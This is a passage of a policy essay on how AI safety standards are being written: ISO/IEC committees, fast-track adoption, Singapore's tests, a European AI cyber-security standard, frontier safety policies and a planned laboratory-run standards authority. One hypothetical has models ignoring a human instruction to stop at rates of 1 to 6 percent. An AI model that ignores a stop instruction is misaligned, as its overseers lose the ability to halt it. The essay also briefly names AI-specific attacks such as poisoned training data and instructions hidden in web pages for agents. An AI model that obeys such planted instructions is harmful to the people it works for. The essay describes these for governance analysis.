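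The exclusion probably makes the proposal more acceptable in Washington, where Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails. OpenAI has elsewhere promised to support compatible international ways of deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". The exclusion and the promise are consistent if standards supply the measurements and governments decide when to slow or stop.

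Outsiders would have trouble checking the most important measurement, the share of a laboratory's AI research that people supervise. A laboratory could report that people supervise nearly all of its research even if an employee only clicks to approve each project. The 1963 nuclear test ban avoided this problem by covering only tests that other countries could detect from outside. A standard for AI research would need inspectors, or at least records that an auditor could trust.

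American leadership may also limit who adopts the standards. OpenAI's *Keeping America out in front on AI* presents American standards as a possible "model for democracies around the world". The institutes that OpenAI suggested building on are in ten countries, including Japan, India and the United Kingdom, but not China. China wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI. It might accept an American-led standard if refusing would put it at a disadvantage, as in the 5G example, but it has less reason to accept a safety standard.

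OpenAI's proposal had no obvious effect on governments by December. The agreement between Trump and Xi a few days later included an incident channel, but Bessent had already pressed for one in the preparatory meetings, so OpenAI deserves little credit for it. When InfoCom reported on the proposal on 23 September, there was still no consensus on basic standards for independent evaluation.

The laboratories kept making their own plans, including one for a standards body called Appia, which would help institutions trust each other's work, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. At the start of December, OpenAI was apparently calling for shared safety thresholds without saying what the first one should be. The source for this is *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, so the details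 need confirmation.

### Whether technical contact survives politics

A defender of standards work could argue that even if politics decides when states reach an agreement, technical forums might still matter. Experts can use them to stay in touch when relations are bad and to prepare work that states can use when relations improve. The best precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which a disarmament conference in Geneva set up in 1976. American, Soviet and other scientists spent two decades designing and testing a global system for detecting nuclear explosions, including during some of the tensest years of the Cold War. When governments finally negotiated a comprehensive test ban in the 1990s, they could build its monitoring system on that work, which was much faster than starting from nothing.

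There are similar contacts in AI. The November 2026 report of the World Internet Conference lists contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent alongside the British Standards Institution and European researchers. They recommend that countries coordinate safety evaluations to produce comparable evidence. If governments later want comparable tests, some of the people who could design them will already know one another. But no leading American laboratory is on the list, and the report does not represent any government's position. It also does not cover military AI, the one subject on which Trump and Xi reportedly reached a specific agreement in November.

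The opposing view is that technical contact lasts only as long as political leaders allow it. In 1998 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on preventing accidents at sea and in the air, and on keeping any accident from becoming a crisis. The talks should have been most valuable when tensions were high, but they stopped in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*.

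SC 42 continued to meet during those months. Neither government can suspend an ISO committee, and companies have commercial reasons to keep sending people. This makes standards bodies harder to interrupt than official talks, which is probably the best argument for them as a means of contact.

The argument is weaker for the subjects that most concerned Cihon. Governments may leave SC 42 alone partly because its documents reveal little they would want to hide. The Geneva seismologists could work together for 20 years because they studied how to detect explosions without explaining how to build bombs. Tests for dangerous AI are harder to separate from the danger, since a good test of whether a model can break into a power grid may teach people something about breaking into one. If a committee began to write such tests, its work would be more useful to states, but they would also have more reason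 to keep their experts at home.

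## Safety standards written outside the formal bodies

Safety researchers can start work on a standard outside a committee. Cihon suggested that some standards might do better if people first developed them independently, then transferred them to an international body under its existing procedures. A small expert group could write a text quickly, and ISO or IEC could then give it the status that regulators and large buyers look for.

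AI developers already follow many standards that no formal standards body wrote. Cihon's examples include TensorFlow and PyTorch, software libraries that became industry-wide standards through use. But he pointed out that the groups behind such standards lack the international bodies' experience in monitoring and enforcing standards worldwide.

### How JTC 1 adopts a finished text

JTC 1, the parent committee of SC 42, has a procedure for publicly available specifications. Under the rules in force when Cihon wrote, the organisation that owned a text first had to apply to become a recognised submitter. It had to show that it made decisions openly, would maintain the document, and offered acceptable patent terms. The national bodies in JTC 1 voted on the application, and the first recognition lasted two years.

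A recognised submitter could then send in a finished specification with a report explaining how it met JTC 1's criteria. The specification skipped the working group and the committee draft and went straight to the national bodies, which voted much as they do at the enquiry stage. This saves about 20 weeks of voting and comment, going by the timetable for ordinary projects, and all of the committee's drafting time.

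The drawback is that outsiders miss the working-draft stage, when a text is easiest to change. National bodies can still ask for changes, but by then the document is complete and its owners have settled most questions among themselves.

Cihon cites the C programming language, PDF and Open XML as precedents for transferring outside standards to formal bodies. Bell Laboratories created C in the early 1970s, and it became an American standard in 1989 and an international one a year later. Adobe introduced PDF in 1993, and ISO adopted it in 2008. C and PDF had each been in wide use for some 15 years before the transfer, so the national bodies were mostly formalising existing practice.

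Microsoft's Open XML format met more opposition. Ecma International, an industry association that had approved the format in 2006, submitted it through a similar fast-track procedure. In the first vote, in September 2007, only 53% of JTC 1's participating members supported the text, well short of the required two thirds, and 26% of all votes were negative, just over the limit of a quarter. National bodies had sent thousands of comments on the document, which was some 6,000 pages long, and they met in Geneva for five days to deal with them. Enough countries then changed their votes for the format to pass in March 2008, with 75% in favour and 14% against.

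All three precedents are network standards, so they don't show that a transfer would give laboratories a reason to adopt a costly safety process. The procedure has also produced a process standard, ISO/IEC 5230, which was published in 2020 and began as a Linux Foundation project on how companies should manage open-source licences. But those companies were protecting themselves against legal trouble, so it is only a partial precedent for a safety process.

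### Singapore's tests

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released a testing framework called AI Verify in 2022 and a toolkit for large language models, Project Moonshot, in 2024. In 2025 it ran a pilot in which specialist firms tested generative AI applications that companies were using or about to use. That year it also drafted a starter kit for testing such applications, which covered four risks: false statements, undesirable content, leaks of confidential data, and vulnerability to prompts designed to defeat safeguards.

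Singapore then proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, on testing generative AI, to SC 42. It didn't need the procedure for finished texts, because a national body can propose a new project directly, but a project proposed this way has to go through all the ordinary stages. SC 42 was still considering the proposal in April 2026. If the subcommittee registered the project at the end of 2026, the 36-month limit would give it until the end of 2029 to reach a final vote.

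The national work exists and Singapore has made its proposal, but the transfer is incomplete. A working group could rewrite whatever Singapore supplied, so it is not yet clear how much of the national material would survive.

The starter kit covers four risks of ordinary products. A bank could use such tests to find out whether its chatbot reveals one customer's balance to another or invents an interest rate. The tests would not show whether the underlying model could help someone make a biological weapon. An agreed method would still make product tests from different countries easier to compare.

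### From a British code to a European standard

The British government completed a transfer much faster, though to a European body. In January 2025 it published a voluntary code of practice on the cyber security of AI and said it would use the code as the basis for a standard at the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). ETSI has company members from all over the world and is one of three bodies that write official European standards, along with CEN and CENELEC.

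| Date | Document | Who approved it |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI | British government |
| April 2025 | ETSI TS 104 223, a technical specification | ETSI's committee on securing AI |
| January 2026 | ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard | National standards bodies, by vote |

The standard keeps the code's 13 principles, which cover an AI system from design to disposal. Under these principles, developers should identify and protect assets such as training data and the model, secure their supply chain, test before release and monitor how the system behaves in use. The principles address ordinary hacking and attacks specific to AI, such as corrupting the training data or hiding instructions in a web page that an AI agent will read.

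Some of this matters a great deal for frontier AI, because keeping a dangerous model off the market achieves little if criminals can steal a copy. But EN 304 223 does not limit how dangerous a model may be. A developer could secure a model that is extremely good at breaking into networks and then sell access to it. The standard also excludes systems that academics build purely for research and do not plan to deploy, which leaves open part of the gap that worried Cihon.

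European standards bodies must adopt EN 304 223 as a national standard and withdraw any national standards that conflict with it. This gives the standard broad reach in Europe, but it isn't an ISO or IEC standard, and it doesn't yet give companies a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

The British code is the best example so far of Cihon's second route working for AI. It had advantages that a safety process for frontier research would lack. Computer security is an old field with settled practices, many companies want secure systems for their own benefit, and a government wrote the text with a particular standards body in mind.

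### Rules for frontier developers

The rules that deal directly with dangerous capabilities mostly came from AI companies and a series of international summits. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) appeared five days before the first summit, which was held in Britain. It described practices that developers might adopt, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and tightening precautions as those abilities grow. The government meant it to complement the work of standards bodies. Companies also published their own policies at the government's request. The government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* acknowledged that nobody had yet established best practice for developing frontier AI safely.

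At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frontier safety policies, and four more joined later. They promised to define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies in December 2025. Every policy in the original August 2024 study used capability thresholds, such as for helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, replicating autonomously or automating AI research.

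ISO/IEC 42001 sets no thresholds for dangerous abilities, so a company that follows it can privately accept the risk from a model that can break into networks. Under the Seoul commitments, the company should already have published a threshold for that ability and said what it would do if a model reached it, so outsiders can complain if the company does something else.

However, the company still chooses the threshold and can rewrite its policy later. METR had to account for several updates in its report. Only twelve of the 20 signatories appear on METR's list of published policies, and none of the twelve is Chinese, although Zhipu AI, from Beijing, signed in Seoul.

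The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has tried to describe the practices its members share. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* explains how developers find out whether a model has abilities that could increase risks to public safety. The Forum calls the paper a snapshot of current practice because the science is advancing quickly. Its *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* says that the measurement of AI safety is still relatively immature. These papers come closest to the collection of tentative practices that Cihon asked for in 2019.

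The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more demanding. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission, which published it in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter requires developers of the most capable models to assess four named risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also set criteria for acceptable risk in advance, generally bring in outside evaluators, and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. Developers write their own criteria, as under ISO/IEC 42001, but must justify them to a regulator. Signing the code is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

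| Rules | Who wrote them | Progress towards a formal standard by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Company safety policies | Each developer | None known |
| Frontier Model Forum papers | The Forum, from its members' practice | None known |
| Seoul commitments | Governments and companies | None known |
| EU code, safety chapter | Independent experts for the Commission | None; the Commission has not requested a harmonised standard |

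The texts that cover frontier AI in the most detail have made the least progress towards becoming standards, partly because nobody seems to have tried very hard. The Forum, for example, was not on SC 42's list of liaisons in June 2026. The texts also aren't ready. An auditor can check whether a developer has met a requirement such as "the developer shall record the test results before release", but can check little against a description of emerging practices.

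The companies may prefer to set their own safety policies because they can revise them whenever they like, whereas changing an ISO standard would require the agreement of dozens of countries. They can use that freedom to replace an outdated test, but they can equally use it to abandon a promise that has become inconvenient.

### Fort's three groups of countries

Fort argued in 2024 that government safety institutes were well placed to carry these practices into formal standards, because they have technical staff, government authority and foreign contacts, and can bring a country's AI companies and researchers together. She also thought their involvement could make the standards more widely available, because the institutes don't need income from selling them.

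She then considered which countries should work together. She judged three possible groups on whether they could keep pace with the technology (responsiveness), whether a wide range of people and countries would trust the result (legitimacy), and how much they knew about frontier AI (expertise).

| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
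| The ten countries and the EU that signed the Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| A worldwide group like SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

Fort suggests that the institutes could take part in all three groups and keep the work consistent, so governments wouldn't have to choose one. For example, a small group of allies might agree on a threshold while China and the United States agree on how to handle an incident.

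The ratings are Fort's own judgements, and one of her examples, interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its outputs), fits badly. She notes that NIST's plan for AI standards lists it among the subjects that need more scientific work before anyone can standardise them, yet she assigns it to the group with the least expertise. Incident response fits better, because NIST considered it both urgent and ready.

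A threshold for frontier models may be the most consequential standard of all, since it could stop a release, yet she assigns it to her first group, which has the lowest legitimacy. That group may be the only one that could agree on a threshold, but, like the coalition that CSET proposed, it would leave out China's laboratories.

### The AI Security Institute's plan

In October 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute announced that it wanted to help developers and others establish best practice that could later inform formal technical standards. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out the new practices and controls that its staff consider most urgent. The institute says it isn't seeking to mandate anything.

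The British plan resembles Cihon's second route more than any of Fort's models, in which institutes would bring their knowledge into groups of countries that write standards together. The plan puts work with companies first and leaves a formal standard for later, with no guarantee of one. Its list of partners is closest to Fort's first group. The institutes' international network is doing something similar, and according to the AI Security Institute (2026) it had completed its first best-practice guidance by its 2026 meeting in Seoul.

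The plan also covers the research stage, which Cihon expected markets to neglect. The institute says that risks now emerge while AI systems are being developed, not only after their release, and is asking for practices that would apply inside the laboratory.

The institute's work depends on access to companies' models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release, but point out that it has no legal power to make companies share models and relies on their goodwill.

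That goodwill looked uncertain in September 2026 after two setbacks described in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model before release, and told it that no organisation outside the United States had access. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the institute until American officials had tested them. By October, access had improved. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as saying that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country relying on foreign technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

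If an institute that can lose its access to models recommends an expensive practice, a laboratory can decline to hand over its next model. The institute's staff may never soften a recommendation to keep that access, but outsiders would find it hard to tell. Fort's claim that institutes bring government authority to standards is therefore weaker for Britain, which has no major frontier developer of its own, than for the United States.

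### An authority run by the laboratories

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for AI, which could be a partnership with government or industry self-regulation. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create an AI standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

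About ten days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to proceed without government oversight. They hoped to launch the group, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) summarises other outlets' reports that the authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The Information relied on unnamed sources, and Stan's outlet, The Next Web, had not verified its report.

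Prothom Alo, a Bangladeshi newspaper that also drew on The Information's story, reported that the companies wanted to turn their existing safety promises into specific, testable standards, but had not decided whether the authority would test models itself. It also reported that people involved in the plan said the US government's CAISI might lack the money and technical capacity to test the most advanced models.

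By early December 2026 there were no reports that the authority had launched, so it was apparently still a plan, though not behind schedule. It is also unclear how the authority relates to Appia, the standards body that OpenAI has described elsewhere.

The model for the authority is FINRA, the body that regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA is private and funded by its members, but the law requires brokers that deal with the public to join. It can fine a firm or expel it from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves its rules and can overturn its decisions. The proposed authority would have no such legal backing or federal oversight. Stan reports that the laboratories had first wanted federal oversight, and that the plan stalled when a draft executive order did not win enough support within the Trump administration. Nobody had said what the authority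 could do to a company that broke its rules.

Private regulation can work with less legal backing than FINRA has. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up an institute that inspects and grades their plants, and the grades affect what operators pay for insurance. Each company knew that another accident anywhere could ruin the whole industry. AI laboratories may now have a similar worry. But the nuclear operators also had a federal regulator that could close a plant, which probably made them more willing to listen to the institute's inspectors.

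The companies had another reason to write standards soon. On 29 September executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* says that each company should have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the results. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. But the accord does not specify what the auditors must test or who they will be. If the new authority writes the tests and certifies the auditors, three of the signatories will have helped decide how they are audited and who can audit them.

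### Speed against independence

The case for letting laboratories write the first draft of a safety standard is strong, because they know things about their models that no committee does and can change a test within weeks. A roughly right rule in 2027 may also do more good than a better one in 2030. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) says that formal standard-setting needs to be much faster.

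ITU also notes a weakness in the companies' tests, which often check for dangerous abilities rather than verify that a system is safe or reliable. A model that shows no ability to design a weapon in tests could still delete a customer's files. If laboratories turned their existing promises into standards, those standards would probably have the same weakness.

A harder problem is that laboratories have a financial interest in lax limits. Suppose that three laboratories measure how often their best models ignore a human instruction to stop, and get 1%, 2% and 6%. They then have to agree on the highest rate allowed for a model on sale. If the decision must be unanimous, the third laboratory will reject any limit below 6%, so the standard will not keep any of their existing models off the market. If two votes are enough, the others could set the limit at 2%, but the third might then leave. A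 laboratory might still accept a strict limit because it wants a good reputation or fears an accident. An outside body with the power to reject lax limits would make strict ones depend less on such motives.

A private American authority would also have trouble reaching the rest of the world. In 2019, Cihon told AI organisations that international standards bodies offered greater reach and legitimacy than closed self-regulatory efforts. He also noted that private groups tend to achieve more when they work with states and within existing institutions. The authority's founders apparently tried to work with one state and didn't get the support they needed.

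They could still use his second route. If the authority launches early in 2027 and takes a year to write its first standard, it could seek recognition from JTC 1 during that year and submit the text in early 2028. The national bodies would need perhaps five months to vote, so an international standard could exist by the second half of 2028. This timetable is optimistic, as the history of Open XML suggests, but it is quicker than that of an ordinary project.

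To be recognised, the authority would have to meet JTC 1's conditions on openness, which may not suit a body run by three competitors. It would then need votes from many countries that have no frontier laboratory to protect, and some of them would probably ask for stricter limits. The authority could refuse to change its text, but it would then lose those countries' votes.
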